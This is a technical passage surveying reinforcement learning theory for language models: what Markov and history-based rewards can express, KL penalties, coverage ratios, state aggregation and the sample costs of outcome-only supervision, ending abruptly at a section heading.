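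Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov rewards over ordinary states rank all infinite trajectories in the same order, and the discount factor is at least 0.5, one return is a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. One return therefore can't be the square root of the other.

Skalse and Abate note an exception for tree-shaped environments, where the new return can be any transformation of the old one. Histories always form a tree, so using them as states removes this limit. They give the exception little weight because they think building the new reward requires detailed knowledge of the environment, and the reward wouldn't produce the same behaviour elsewhere. But this objection doesn't apply if the reward can depend on the history. With no discounting, the designer can again set the new reward at each step to f(g + r) − f(g), where g is the total so far and r is the original reward.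 These rewards sum to f(G) − f(0) in any environment, where G is the final total, and the designer doesn't need to know the transition probabilities.

Other attitudes to risk still can't be expressed because they don't rank policies by the average of a score. Suppose a designer ranks policies by their mean return minus three times the variance. A policy that always earns 0 has a value of 0, and one that always earns 1 has a value of 1. A policy that follows one or the other with equal probability has a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, so its value is −0.25. Under any U, this mixture's value would be the average of the other two policies' values, so it couldn't rank below both.

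Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average return over the worst fraction α of episodes. With α = ½, a policy that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability has a CVaR of 0, the same as a policy that always earns 0. An average score would put it halfway between always earning 0 and always earning 1. However, ordinary reinforcement learning can still find the policy with the highest CVaR, because of an identity:

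CVaR = the maximum over c of { c − (1/α) × E[max(c − G, 0)] }

For a fixed cut-off c, the expression in braces is the average of a per-episode score, which equals c minus 1/α times any shortfall of the return below c. The agent needs a running total of its rewards to know how far it is from the cut-off. A history state already contains this information, but a compact state needs one extra number.

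The designer also has to search for the right cut-off c. In the choice between a certain 5 and the gamble on 11, with α = ½, a cut-off of 5 gives the certain option a value of 5 and the gamble 0. A cut-off of 11 gives them −1 and 0, so training with it would choose the gamble. The search picks the cut-off with the highest best value, which here is 5, reached at a cut-off of 5. With the right cut-off, every policy that maximizes the average score also maximizes CVaR, although the score may rank other policies differently.

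### Strict priorities between objectives

Some designers want one objective to take absolute priority. They would compare policies by average safety and use average helpfulness only to break ties. This is called a lexicographic ordering.

Skalse and Abate prove that a Markov reward can express a combination of several objectives only if the combination is equivalent to a weighted sum. A lexicographic ordering isn't equivalent to a weighted sum unless at most one of the objectives makes a real difference to the ranking. Using histories as states doesn't help, because the designer is still comparing averages over episodes. If safety has a weight of 1,000 and helpfulness a weight of 1, giving up 0.001 points of safety for more than one point of helpfulness still increases the total reward. A larger weight on safety increases the helpfulness needed to make up for the loss, but never rules out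 the trade.

Subramani and colleagues prove that, in general, no assignment of numbers to policies can reproduce an ordering that ranks policies by one objective and uses a second only to break ties. This holds whether or not the numbers are averages. In their example, the agent makes two choices in a row. The first objective rises with the probability of A in the first choice, and the second with the probability of B in the second choice. Policies with the same probability of A differ in the second objective, so their numbers must span a range. Ranges for different probabilities of A can't overlap, because the first objective takes priority. This would require uncountably many separate ranges, but the number line has room for only countably many, since each must contain a different rational number.

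A designer who cares only about the best policy can avoid the problem. A fixed environment with finite episodes has finitely many deterministic policies, so a large enough weight on safety makes the optimal policies the ones that are best under the strict priority. The reward may still rank the other policies incorrectly. Skalse and Abate think this matters because training in complex environments often doesn't find an optimal policy, so a reward also needs to rank suboptimal policies correctly.

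They also consider maximizing the lower of two average scores. Suppose one policy always helps the first of two groups of users, another always helps the second, and a third helps each group half the time. Their average scores for the two groups are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5). The third policy is best by this standard, but no U gives it a higher value than both of the others.

Skalse and Abate suggest the intuitive explanation that the agent's best choice may depend on how much of each reward it has already received. This fits a designer who cares about the lower of the two scores within each episode, and putting the history in the state solves that case. If the designer cares instead about the lower of the two average scores across episodes, flipping a coin works as well as keeping count, and the ranking remains inexpressible even with the full history.

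### What the agent could have done

"You should always be able to return to the start" is what Skalse and Abate call a modal task, because it depends on what is possible as well as on what happens. An agent can satisfy it without ever returning. They suggest that such tasks can make behaviour more robust. If some danger is greater in the real world than in the simulator, an agent that avoids states close to the danger is safer there than one that avoids only the danger.

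An ordinary reward can express a modal task in any one environment, because the designer can work out which states the agent can return from and penalize the others. But Skalse and Abate prove that no single reward expresses the task in every environment, unless the ranking the task requires doesn't really depend on what is possible.

A reward computed from the full history can depend on what is possible only if past events reveal it. Suppose an agent walks through a door and finishes its job on the other side. In one building the door locks behind it, and in another it doesn't. If the agent never tries to go back, its history is the same in both buildings, and so is any reward computed from that history. Similarly, if a software agent backs up some files and deletes the originals, its history contains the backup command but may not show whether anyone could restore the files.

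A grader with access to the environment can try the door or restore the backup after the episode, so the score depends on information outside the agent's history. Over many episodes, the agent can learn which actions tend to be reversible.

Skalse and Abate sketch a different solution, in which the agent learns its main task and, at the same time, how well it could get back to the start from each state. The method multiplies the reward for the main task by a number that is zero when the agent can't get back to the start. They expect this to work but leave building and testing it to future research.

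These limits matter much less when a model only writes text, because each action adds a token and the designer knows every possible continuation. The limits matter more for agents that use tools, since the designer may not know what those tools can undo.

### What a KL penalty adds

Plain reward maximization puts all of a model's probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They list areas where researchers had observed it, including translation, summarization and code generation.

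The KL penalty used in language-model training changes this. For a single prompt, let π be the policy, π₀ the reference model, r(y) the score of response y, and β the strength of the penalty. Training then maximizes

E[r(y)] − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here KL(π, π₀) is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the policy's own responses. The optimal policy is

π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, solve this equation for r(y) and substitute the result into the objective, which becomes

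β log Z − β × KL(π, π\*)

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) gives this derivation line by line. The KL term is zero if π and π\* are identical and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only optimum. The formula is the same for human-feedback training and for verifiable rewards, as *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) observes, and only the source of r differs.

A designer can also work backwards from a target distribution by setting

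r(y) = β log(target(y)/π₀(y))

This makes the target the unique optimum, provided that it gives positive probability to exactly the responses that the reference model can produce.

Suppose the reference model plays rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the target is one third each. With β = 1, the rewards are log(0.333/0.6) = −0.588 for rock, 0.105 for paper and 1.204 for scissors.

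| Policy | Average reward | KL penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third each | 0.241 | 0.241 | 0 |
| The reference model | −0.201 | 0 | −0.201 |
| Always scissors | 1.204 | 2.303 | −1.099 |

Always playing scissors would be optimal without the penalty. The penalty makes equal probabilities the unique optimum, which no score for single episodes could do alone. It can do this because it isn't linear in the trajectory probabilities. Korbak and colleagues show that one can include the penalty in the reward, but the new reward contains log π(y), so the value of a response changes as the policy changes.

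This method requires the designer to know both the target and reference probabilities. It is also sensitive to β. Halving β without changing the rewards changes the optimal probabilities to 1/9 for rock, 2/9 for paper and 2/3 for scissors. Finite rewards can't forbid a response, though they can make it very rare. With β = 0.1, lowering a response's reward by 1 divides its odds by about 22,000.

An agent in a random environment can't match an arbitrary distribution over trajectories, because it doesn't control the environment. For example, if a tool fails half the time whatever the agent does, no reward can change that rate. The target therefore has to be a policy. If the designer sets the total reward to the sum of β log(target/reference) over all the agent's actions, the target policy is again the unique optimum.

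The KL penalty doesn't make the two-prompt task expressible either. Training averages the objective over prompts, and each prompt has its own normalizing constant Z. *Probing Visual Language Priors in VLMs* (2025) derives this for questions about images, where Z depends only on the question, the image and the reference model. The best response to x therefore doesn't depend on how the model responds to y. Each policy's total is still one term for x plus one term for y, so J(AB) + J(BA) = J(AA) + J(BB) holds with the penalty included. If A and B have equal scores and equal probabilities under the reference model for each prompt, the optimal policy answers both prompts at random and completes the task only half the time.

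### Scoring several episodes together

A grader that sees both answers can express the two-prompt task. Suppose the trainer runs the model separately on x and y and gives the pair a score of 1 if the answers differ. If the model answers A to x with probability p and A to y with probability q, the average score is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q

The score is 1 for AB and BA and 0 for AA and BB. The formula multiplies two probabilities that come from the same policy, so it isn't linear in the probabilities of single episodes. It is also harder to learn from in one respect, because if the model starts with p and q both at ½, changing either one alone doesn't change the average score.

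Putting both prompts in one conversation would also let a grader compare the answers. But the model could read its first answer before giving the second, so it might learn to be consistent within a conversation but not across conversations.

Scoring pairs of moves can also reward randomness. If the model plays rock, paper or scissors twice, independently, and earns 1 when the two moves differ, its average score is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities of the three moves. The average reaches its maximum of 2/3 only when all three moves are equally likely. The 0.6/0.3/0.1 policy scores 0.54, and any deterministic policy scores 0. Unlike the KL method, scoring pairs doesn't require the designer to know the reference probabilities.

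Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, is a similar case. Suppose the right answer is A or B with equal probability, and nothing in the prompt indicates which. Every policy that answers A or B has a success rate of ½ per attempt. With four attempts, a policy that always answers A still succeeds half the time, but one that picks at random succeeds with probability 1 − (½)⁴, or about 0.94. A grader that scores each attempt separately gives both policies the same average score, but a grader that scores all four together can give the random policy a higher one.

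GRPO doesn't do this, even though it samples responses in groups, because the grader scores each response separately. Dividing by the group's standard deviation changes the objective slightly. With a pass-or-fail grader, very large groups and no other adjustments, the average update increases 2 arcsin(√p) instead of p, where p is the success rate on the prompt. This function isn't linear, but it always rises with p, so it doesn't reward variety among correct answers. The objective also has a separate term for each prompt, so it can't express the two-prompt task.

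For objectives that depend on several averages, Skalse and Abate suggest directly increasing the designer's function of those averages. If the function is smooth, its slope with respect to each average gives that objective's current weight, and an ordinary training step can use those weights. If the goal is to raise the lower of two averages, a smooth approximation of the minimum would put most of the weight on whichever is currently lower. The weights have to change during training, which a fixed reward doesn't allow.

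### The cases that matter for language models

Many language-model tasks don't require a particular distribution over outputs. When there is a known correct answer, the designer is usually happy for the model to give it every time. Korbak and colleagues concede that a user may also want only the best translation or summary, but argue that a full distribution shows how uncertain the model is, and that the single most likely output is often poor.

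The remaining limits matter most for goals about how a model behaves across many conversations, such as giving varied answers when thousands of people ask for story ideas. A KL penalty can preserve variety that the reference model already has, and scoring groups of responses can create more.

Limits on rates are another requirement that a fixed reward can't express, even when the state is the whole history. To keep refusals of harmless requests below 1%, a designer can penalize the model for each refusal and adjust the penalty until the rate is low enough. This replaces the constraint with a weighted sum and relies on the designer adjusting the penalty to meet the limit.

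Some goals defined over many episodes, such as calibration, can still be rewarded by scoring each episode separately. A model is calibrated if events it assigns a 70% probability happen 70% of the time, which nobody can check from one conversation. Suppose the model assigns an event probability s, and the penalty is (s − 1)² if the event happens and s² if it doesn't. If the true probability is 0.7, the average penalty is lowest at s = 0.7.

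A grader who doesn't know the right answer can't enforce consistency by scoring each decision separately. If a model rejects one job applicant and accepts another who differs only in name, each decision may look reasonable by itself, so the grader has to compare the two to penalize the difference.

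## Learning theory on treating every history as a state

A reward over full histories can express any scoring of finished episodes, but treating every history as a state can make it harder for the agent to learn from that reward. A history gets longer with every step, so the same one cannot occur twice within an episode. It can occur again in a later episode only if every action and observation up to that point is the same.

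Much of reinforcement learning relies on visiting the same state many times. A thermostat that has turned the heater on a thousand times at 65°F can average what happened next, and can use that estimate whether the room was warming up or cooling down. If each state is a full history, most of those thousand visits are to different states. There is then almost nothing to average, and an estimate for one state doesn't apply to any other.

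In *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs*, Hutter (2014) traces the problem to the Bellman equation, which many algorithms use to estimate values. It sets a state's value equal to the expected next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. With ordinary states, an agent can estimate the probabilities in this equation by counting how often one state follows another. When the states are histories, the right side of the equation always refers to a longer history than the left. Hutter concludes that no algorithm based on counting visits to histories can work.

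### A billion sequences or 60 choices

*Breaking the Capability Ceiling of LLM Post-Training by Reintroducing Markov States* (Yuan and Xie, 2026) uses a combination lock to illustrate the disadvantage of treating every history as a state. The lock has a row of positions, with two moves available at each. The correct move takes the agent to the next position, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every move loses the agent 1 point except the one that opens the lock.

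With 30 positions and two possible moves at each, there are 60 pairs of a position and a move. A learner that can see its position and never repeats a mistake opens the lock within 495 moves. In the worst case, it makes 30 wrong moves, 30 right moves at new positions, and 435 moves to return to where it was before each mistake.

There are 2³⁰ sequences of 30 moves, or about 1.07 billion. A learner that knows only which moves it has made and whether the lock opened has to try about half of them on average.

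This comparison changes both what the learner observes and how many states it must distinguish. The action-history learner doesn't observe its position, although in a deterministic environment its past moves determine that position. A full history, in the sense used so far, would also include the positions the agent observed. But a learner that treated each full history as a separate state would still have about a billion states to distinguish.

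### The coverage ratio

How much the number of histories matters depends on which of them the agent needs to visit. The coverage ratio measures this. For a given history and action, it is

coverage ratio = (probability under the best policy) / (probability under the policy that collects the data)

If the best policy always reaches a history and the current policy reaches it once in 100 episodes, the ratio is 100. A high ratio means poor coverage, because the agent rarely collects data on the situations that matter most. The same definition works for compact states, using the probability of reaching the state instead of the history.

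Yuan and Xie prove an upper bound on how far training can fall short of the best policy, once for policies that read the action history and once for policies that read a compact state. They assume a deterministic environment and rewards between 0 and 1 at each step. The two bounds are

Action histories: shortfall ≤ H ε_opt + H √C_history ε_stat

Compact states: shortfall ≤ H ε_opt + H √C_state ε_stat + 2H³ ε_P

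The shortfall is the value of the best policy minus that of the best policy found during training. The other symbols are:

- H is the number of steps in an episode.
- ε_opt is the error from imperfect policy updates. For standard methods it shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T updates.
- ε_stat is the typical error in the learner's advantage estimates, measured on the data it collects. An action's advantage is how much better it is than the policy's average choice in the same situation.
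- C_history and C_state are the average squared coverage ratio over the current policy's data, at whichever step and stage of training is worst.
- ε_P is an upper limit on how often the learner's model of the environment predicts the wrong next state.

The coverage ratio enters because the shortfall depends on the advantages along the best policy's path, while the learner's estimates are accurate along the current policy's path. To account for this difference, the proof weights each error by the ratio and then applies the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which gives the square root.

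The last term bounds the loss from errors in the compact state. The chance that the predicted state is wrong at any given step is at most Hε_P. A wrong state changes the advantage by at most 2H, and there are H steps, so the total is at most 2H³ε_P. For 30 steps this is 54,000ε_P, and the highest possible return is 30, so the bound is uninformative unless the model errs less than once in 1,800 predictions. If a program computes the state exactly, as it can for a board game, the term is zero.

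### When merging histories helps

Suppose an agent answers 30 true-or-false questions and gets one point for each right answer. The question number is a sufficient state. If the current policy guesses at random, it gets all 30 right with probability 1/2³⁰, so the coverage ratio over histories reaches 2³⁰. But it reaches every question in every episode and answers each correctly half the time, so the ratio over pairs of question number and answer is 2.

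When the best policy always follows a single path, the average squared ratio equals the ratio itself. The square root in the bound is therefore 32,768 for histories and 1.41 for compact states. With ε_stat at 0.01, the middle term is about 9,830 for histories and 0.42 for compact states, on a test with a maximum score of 30.

Compact states don't always lower the ratio this much. The table gives the highest ratio for a policy that chooses at random.

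| Task with 30 steps | Compact state | Ratio over histories | Ratio over compact states |
|---|---|---|---|
| One point per right answer | Question number | 2³⁰ | 2 |
| One point for a perfect test only | Question number, and whether there has been a mistake | 2³⁰ | 2³⁰ |
| Combination lock | Position | 2³⁰ | 2³⁰ |

In the lock, the only way to reach position 20 by step 20 is to make 19 right moves in a row, so merging histories doesn't change how often a random policy gets there. Yuan and Xie argue that linear coverage is enough for the lock because the number of states grows only linearly with its length. That would be true of a policy that visited all the positions about equally often, but a random policy almost never reaches the last ones. The learner that needs 495 moves succeeds because it can see its position and explores systematically.

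Both results are upper bounds, and a higher upper bound for one method doesn't prove that the method performs worse. In the first task, the history bound on the shortfall is thousands of points, but the shortfall can't exceed 30, so the bound gives no information about how well the learner will do.

The bounds also allow for the worst case, in which the estimation errors are concentrated where the best policy goes. A neural network doesn't keep a separate estimate for every history, so it may learn that the answer to question 12 is "true" whatever the agent answered before. Its estimates are then just as good for histories it has never seen. Yuan and Xie assume the same ε_stat for both kinds of learner, so their propositions don't cover how well a network generalizes. In their experiments, the models that read compact states generally did better.

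### What a pretrained model changes

A language model's choices aren't random when training starts. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, study how the resources needed for training depend on the starting model. They treat the whole response as one action and count separately how many responses the grader scores and how many the learner samples from a model.

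Their measure of coverage is the highest ratio, over all prompts and responses, between the probability of a response under the optimal policy with a KL penalty and its probability under the reference model. They prove that the number of samples must be at least of the order of

min { coverage, exp(R_max/β) }

where R_max is the highest possible reward and β is the strength of the penalty.

This is a simplified form of the theorem, which sets R_max to 1 and considers policies that adjust the reference model's probabilities using a weighted sum of d features of the response. An algorithm that works on every such task with coverage up to C must either have the grader score at least an eighth as many responses as there are possible responses, or use a number of samples at least on the order of the smallest of C, exp(1/(2β)) and exp(β²d/2). The last term doesn't matter once d is at least 1/β³.

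The proof uses a task with one prompt and one hidden response that earns a high reward. The learner can sample from the reference model until it finds that response, which takes a number of samples about equal to the coverage ratio. It can instead guess feature weights that would make the response likely, but the number of guesses needed grows exponentially with the number of features.

When rewards lie between 0 and R_max, a response can be at most exp(R_max/β) times as likely under the optimal policy as under the reference model. The term exp(R_max/β) is therefore the highest value that coverage can take, so it isn't a less demanding alternative to good coverage.

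For a pass-or-fail grader, coverage on a prompt is easy to work out from the optimal-policy formula given earlier. If the reference model succeeds with probability p, the ratio for every correct response is

exp(1/β) / (1 − p + p exp(1/β))

This ratio is never more than 1/p. With β = 0.05, it is about 100 for a success rate of one in 100 and about 998,000 for a rate of one in a million. With β = 0.1, the one-in-a-million case gives only about 21,600, because the penalty is so strong that the optimal policy itself succeeds just 2% of the time.

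The length of the response doesn't appear in this formula, so a model that already solves a problem once in 100 attempts needs about 100 samples to find a solution, however many responses are possible. This is a large part of why reinforcement learning on whole histories is feasible for language models. It also suggests that training will require many samples on problems the model almost never solves. Yuan and Xie cite the result as evidence of a limit on what reinforcement learning can add to a pretrained model.

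The theorem shows only that some tasks with poor coverage are hard, and its hard task has a single prompt. A model that trains on many prompts may learn something from the easier ones that raises its success rate on the others. The theorem also applies only to learners that find responses by sampling from a model, so it doesn't cover training on worked solutions written by people.

Poor coverage requires more computation but not necessarily more grading. Foster and colleagues describe an earlier algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best using a number of graded responses proportional to d²/ε², however poor the coverage, but nobody knows how to run it efficiently. Their own algorithm, SpannerSampling, draws many responses from the reference model but at first sends a pair to the grader only if its features differ enough from those of pairs already graded. The amount of grading therefore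 doesn't depend on coverage, though the number of samples grows polynomially as coverage worsens.

They also show that using full histories as states doesn't always require exponentially many samples. Suppose the optimal policy is twice as likely as the reference model to choose the right token at each of 30 steps. The probability ratio is then 2 for each token but 2³⁰ for the whole response. A second algorithm, which works backwards from the last token, needs a number of samples polynomial in the single-token ratio, even though each state is still the prompt plus all the tokens so far.

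This result requires the extra assumption that a weighted sum of known features can describe the optimal choice at every step. The features must therefore distinguish promising beginnings from unpromising ones. If a lock has an arbitrary code and the only reward is for opening it, a small set of features can do this only if the features reveal the code. The learner must also be able to restart from any earlier point in a response, which is easy with text but may be impossible once an agent has sent an email.

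### Mapping histories to fewer states

General reinforcement learning, a branch of the theory that makes no assumption about the environment, starts from full histories and looks for ways to merge them. Hutter defines a map from histories to a smaller set of states. Under the simplest condition on the map, any two histories mapped to the same state must give the same probabilities for the next state and reward after each action. The merged process is then an ordinary Markov decision process, and Hutter proves that its optimal values and policy are also optimal for the original process.

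Many familiar states meet this condition. In chess against an opponent with a fixed strategy, the position is enough. In a partially observable environment with known rules, an agent can replace its history with the probability it assigns to each hidden state.

The condition also gives a test for the summaries that language-model agents use when their context fills up. A summary fails if it omits something the grader will later check. Yuan and Xie point out that a shorter history isn't automatically a Markov state, and that existing summarization methods don't enforce the condition.

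Hutter's main result is that histories can be merged if they have nearly the same optimal value for each action, even if the merged process isn't Markov. One can then build a small Markov decision process whose solution is close to optimal for the original problem, although the small process doesn't accurately predict what happens next.

This limits the number of states needed for any problem. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, every value lies between 0 and 10. Rounding values to the nearest 0.1 gives about 100 levels, so two actions give about 10,000 combinations, however long the histories are. Guaranteeing good performance requires finer rounding, and the number of states grows exponentially with the number of actions. A language model that chooses among 100,000 tokens would need an astronomical number of states under this scheme.

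Another difficulty is that grouping histories by their optimal values requires knowing those values, which the agent is still trying to learn. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, extends Hutter's approach from merging histories to merging actions as well, and shows that agents with suitable abstractions can perform optimally in a very wide range of environments. He offers foundations for future algorithms that would let an agent find those abstractions itself, but not a complete solution.

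### Goals with no deadline

Some goals can't be learned with guarantees even when the environment has only a few states. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) studies goals written in linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until". The agent tries to maximize the probability that its infinite trajectory satisfies the formula.

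The required guarantee is a standard one called PAC ("probably approximately correct"). For any ε and δ, the learned policy must be within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ. The number of samples can grow at most polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions, and the guarantee must hold in every environment.

Their theorem is that a formula can be learned in this sense if and only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to decide whether a trajectory satisfies it. "The light is on for the first two steps" qualifies, but "the agent eventually reaches the goal" and "the agent never enters the trap" do not, because they may take unlimited time to decide.

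A pair of environments shows why. In both, the agent starts in a state it rarely leaves. In one, action *a* leads to the goal with a small probability p at each step, and action *b* leads to a permanent trap with the same probability. In the other, the effects of the two actions are swapped. Always choosing the right action is certain to reach the goal eventually, but the agent can only guess which action is right until it has seen one of these rare transitions.

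To be right with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent needs at least log(2δ)/log(1 − p) samples. For δ = 0.1, that is 16 samples if p is 0.1, about 1,600 if p is 0.001, and about 1.6 million if p is one in a million. The agent doesn't know p, so no number of samples is enough for every environment. Yang and colleagues also ran several existing algorithms, and the number of samples these algorithms needed rose steeply as p fell.

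Two ways to restore the guarantee are to assume a known minimum for the transition probabilities and to change the objective. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) describes several methods that replace the formula with a reward scheme containing extra parameters. The best policy for that scheme becomes the best one for the formula only as the parameters approach a limit they can't reach.

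Finite episodes avoid the problem because a very rare transition hardly affects the result. If an episode lasts 100 steps and p is one in a million, even the best policy reaches the goal in only about one episode in 10,000, so choosing the wrong action barely lowers the chance of reaching it. Language-model training normally limits tokens or turns, so "never reveal the password during this episode" is a learnable goal in this sense, but the same rule is not learnable for an assistant that runs indefinitely.

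For finite goals, the number of samples needed for the guarantee is polynomial in the number of environment states. That number can be small when the states are compact, as in the 30-position lock. But it grows exponentially with the length of the episode if every history counts as a separate state, so the guarantee may still require more samples than anyone could collect.

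## Learning theory on a single score at the end

How much a learner gains from visiting a state also depends on the feedback it gets there. In language-model training, the feedback is usually one score at the end of the episode instead of a process reward for each step.

Suppose a student takes the same test of 30 true-or-false questions repeatedly, guessing at random each time. If the teacher marks every question, one test is enough to learn all the answers, because a wrong "true" means that the answer is "false". If the teacher reports only the number of right answers, about 30 tests are enough, since each total gives one equation in the 30 unknown answers. If the teacher reports only whether the test was perfect, the student will need about a billion tests on average to get a perfect one. How much a single score slows learning therefore depends on how that score combines the steps.

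### Recovering step rewards from a total

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compare process supervision, where the learner sees a reward for each step, with outcome supervision, where it sees only their sum. They start from a fixed dataset of trajectories with totals and turn it into one with step rewards:

1. Split the trajectories into two halves.
2. On the first half, find the step-reward function whose sums come closest to the recorded totals, by least squares.
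3. Use that function to fill in the missing step rewards on the second half.
4. Run any algorithm that learns from step rewards.

They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the fitted rewards misjudge the value of any policy by at most a constant times

√( H³ × C × log(|R|/δ) / n )

Here H is the number of steps, n is the number of trajectories, |R| is the number of candidate reward functions, and C is the policy's highest coverage ratio for any state and action. Returns lie between 0 and 1.

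The surprising part is that C refers to single states and actions. Least squares makes the totals accurate only for the kinds of trajectory in the data, so one might expect the error to depend on the coverage ratio for whole trajectories. As with the earlier 30-question test, the ratio is 2³⁰ for whole trajectories but only 2 for a question and an answer. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, use a sharper version of the lemma behind the result:

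(average error in the total under the new policy)² ≤ H × C × (average squared error in the total over the data)

For the test, H × C is 60 instead of about a billion. Because random tests contain every combination of answers, errors on different questions can cancel out only if they are the same whatever the answers. The learner might always give question 12 too much credit and question 13 too little, but this doesn't affect which answers look best.

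Jia and colleagues conclude that outcome supervision is statistically no harder than process supervision, up to factors polynomial in the number of steps, H. They suggest that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. A polynomial factor can still be large. For example, H³ is 27,000 when H is 30.

They also consider learners that can run a policy from intermediate points of an episode, and prove that the advantage function of any policy can serve as the process reward. The sum of one policy's advantages along another policy's trajectories equals, on average, the difference in value between the two, so maximizing this sum also maximizes the true return. Maximizing the sum of action values instead can lead to a worse policy, because that sum counts the same expected future reward at every step and so rewards staying in promising states.

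### How much a single number costs

Ren and Xie worked out more precisely how much harder learning becomes with only a final score. They assume each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so the return over H steps is at most H. Their algorithm, OPAC, starts with a random policy. In each round it looks for a step-reward function and a value function that fit the recorded totals and each other. Among the pairs that fit well, it favours those that rate the current policy lowest relative to the actions in the data. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher estimated values. This pessimism stops the learner from preferring actions merely because the data rarely include them. As a result, the data need to cover only the best policy, not every policy the algorithm might produce.

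OPAC gets within ε of the best policy using on the order of H⁴C/ε² trajectories, ignoring logarithmic factors. Ren and Xie also prove that some tasks with C at most 2 require on the order of H⁴/ε² trajectories with any algorithm. Earlier work gives a lower bound of order H³/ε² when the learner sees every step's reward. Ren and Xie attribute the extra factor of H to compressing H rewards into one number.

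In the hard example, the state is just the step number. At each step, one action has an average reward of (1 + Δ)/2 and the other (1 − Δ)/2, and the learner doesn't know which is which. The final score is either 0 or H, and the probability of H is the sum of the average rewards of the actions taken, divided by H. The score therefore equals that sum on average, but it is extremely noisy.

Much of the cost comes from this noise. Suppose the learner judges each action by averaging the feedback from trajectories that contain it. Ignoring constants, it then needs the following numbers of trajectories on this example:

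| What the learner sees | Trajectories | For 30 steps and ε = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| A noisy reward of 0 or 1 at every step | H²/ε² | 100 |
| The sum of those noisy rewards | H³/ε² | 3,000 |
| A single score of 0 or H | H⁴/ε² | 90,000 |

Seeing only the sum of the rewards makes learning harder by a factor of H, and replacing that sum with a score of 0 or H makes it harder by another factor of H. A grader that gave exact totals would therefore be much easier to learn from than one that gave only 0 or H.

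The constant in the lower bound is also small. For 30 steps, the theorem applies only with at least 57,600 trajectories, and at 57,600 the shortfall it guarantees is less than 0.004 points out of a possible 30. The bound shows how the number of trajectories needed grows with H, but it is little help in estimating that number for a particular task.

Human-feedback data often record only which of two responses a person preferred. Ren and Xie prove a bound for this case with the same leading dependence on H and C, multiplied by a factor that depends on how people choose. They assume that the probability of preferring one trajectory is a logistic function of γ times the difference in returns. They treat this model as fixed, but the factor grows exponentially with γH. For 30 steps, it multiplies the error bound by about 67 if γ is 0.1 and by about 4.6 million if γ is 1. When one trajectory is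 much better than the other, people almost always choose it, so their choices reveal little about how much better it is.

### Learners that collect their own data

A learner that interacts with the environment also has to decide what to try. Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, measure how hard this is by coverability, written C_cov. It is the lowest coverage ratio that a single data distribution could guarantee for every policy. With returns between 0 and 1, their algorithm needs on the order of C_cov H³/ε² episodes, times a factor for the complexity of the reward and value functions it considers.

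In each round, the algorithm looks for a reward function and a value function that fit the past scores and predict the highest return from the start. It then tests the resulting policy in H episodes. It follows the policy for one step in the first episode, two in the second and so on, and finishes each episode with a fixed reference policy. The two functions must be chosen together. Chen and colleagues show that a learner that fits the rewards first and then explores can get stuck with a policy that collects no informative data, and may never find a good one.

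They also construct a problem in which learning from only the total reward takes far more episodes than learning from step rewards, even though the problem has just two steps and the learner knows the transition probabilities. The reward is a generalized linear function, which is a nonlinear function of a weighted sum of d features. Existing algorithms that see step rewards need order d²/ε² episodes, but any algorithm that sees only the total needs a number exponential in d. Doubling d quadruples the number of episodes needed with step rewards, but roughly squares the number needed with only the total.

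The score in this problem is still a sum of step rewards, so a score can be hard to learn from even when it is a sum. This doesn't contradict the upper bound, because the bound depends on C_cov, which can be exponentially large. A learner that sees step rewards can use the known form of the reward function to avoid trying everything.

These results use different scales for returns. For 30 steps, an error of 0.1 on the scale used by Jia and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues corresponds to an error of 3 on Ren and Xie's. Dividing all returns by H turns Ren and Xie's H⁴/ε² into H²/ε², but the results still aren't directly comparable. After the division, no step can be worth more than 1/H, whereas the other two papers allow a single step to account for the whole return.

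### When one failure spoils the episode

Ren and Xie also study scores that combine step rewards in other ways. In their all-success task, each step's reward is 0 or 1 and the final score is the product

r₁ × r₂ × … × r_H

so the episode scores 1 only if every step succeeds. They prove that any learner working from a fixed dataset may need order 2ᴴ trajectories, even if the transitions are deterministic and the coverage ratio for states and actions is 2.

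The hard example is the student's test with a perfect-or-not mark. The state is the question number, there are two possible answers, and a hidden code of H bits gives the right ones. The policy that collects the data answers at random. The proof has three steps:

1. If a policy gives the right answer to some question with a probability of ½ or less, it gets a perfect test at most half the time and so falls at least ½ short of the best policy. A policy that does better must favour the right answer to every question, so one can read the code off it.
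2. Take any two codes. A random test gets the same mark under both unless it matches one of them exactly, which has probability 2 × 2⁻ᴴ. With n tests, the chance that any of them distinguishes the two codes is at most n × 2¹⁻ᴴ.
3. If no test distinguishes them, the learner can do no better than guess. For at least one of the codes, its average shortfall is therefore at least ¼(1 − n × 2¹⁻ᴴ).

For 30 questions, the shortfall is at least 1/8 with up to 2²⁸ (about 268 million) tests. Counting the possible codes gives a stronger result. If the code is equally likely to be any of the 2³⁰ sequences, a million random tests have about a 1 in 1,074 chance of including it. If none of them is the code, the student learns only that those million sequences are wrong.

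### One bit to represent, a billion tests to learn

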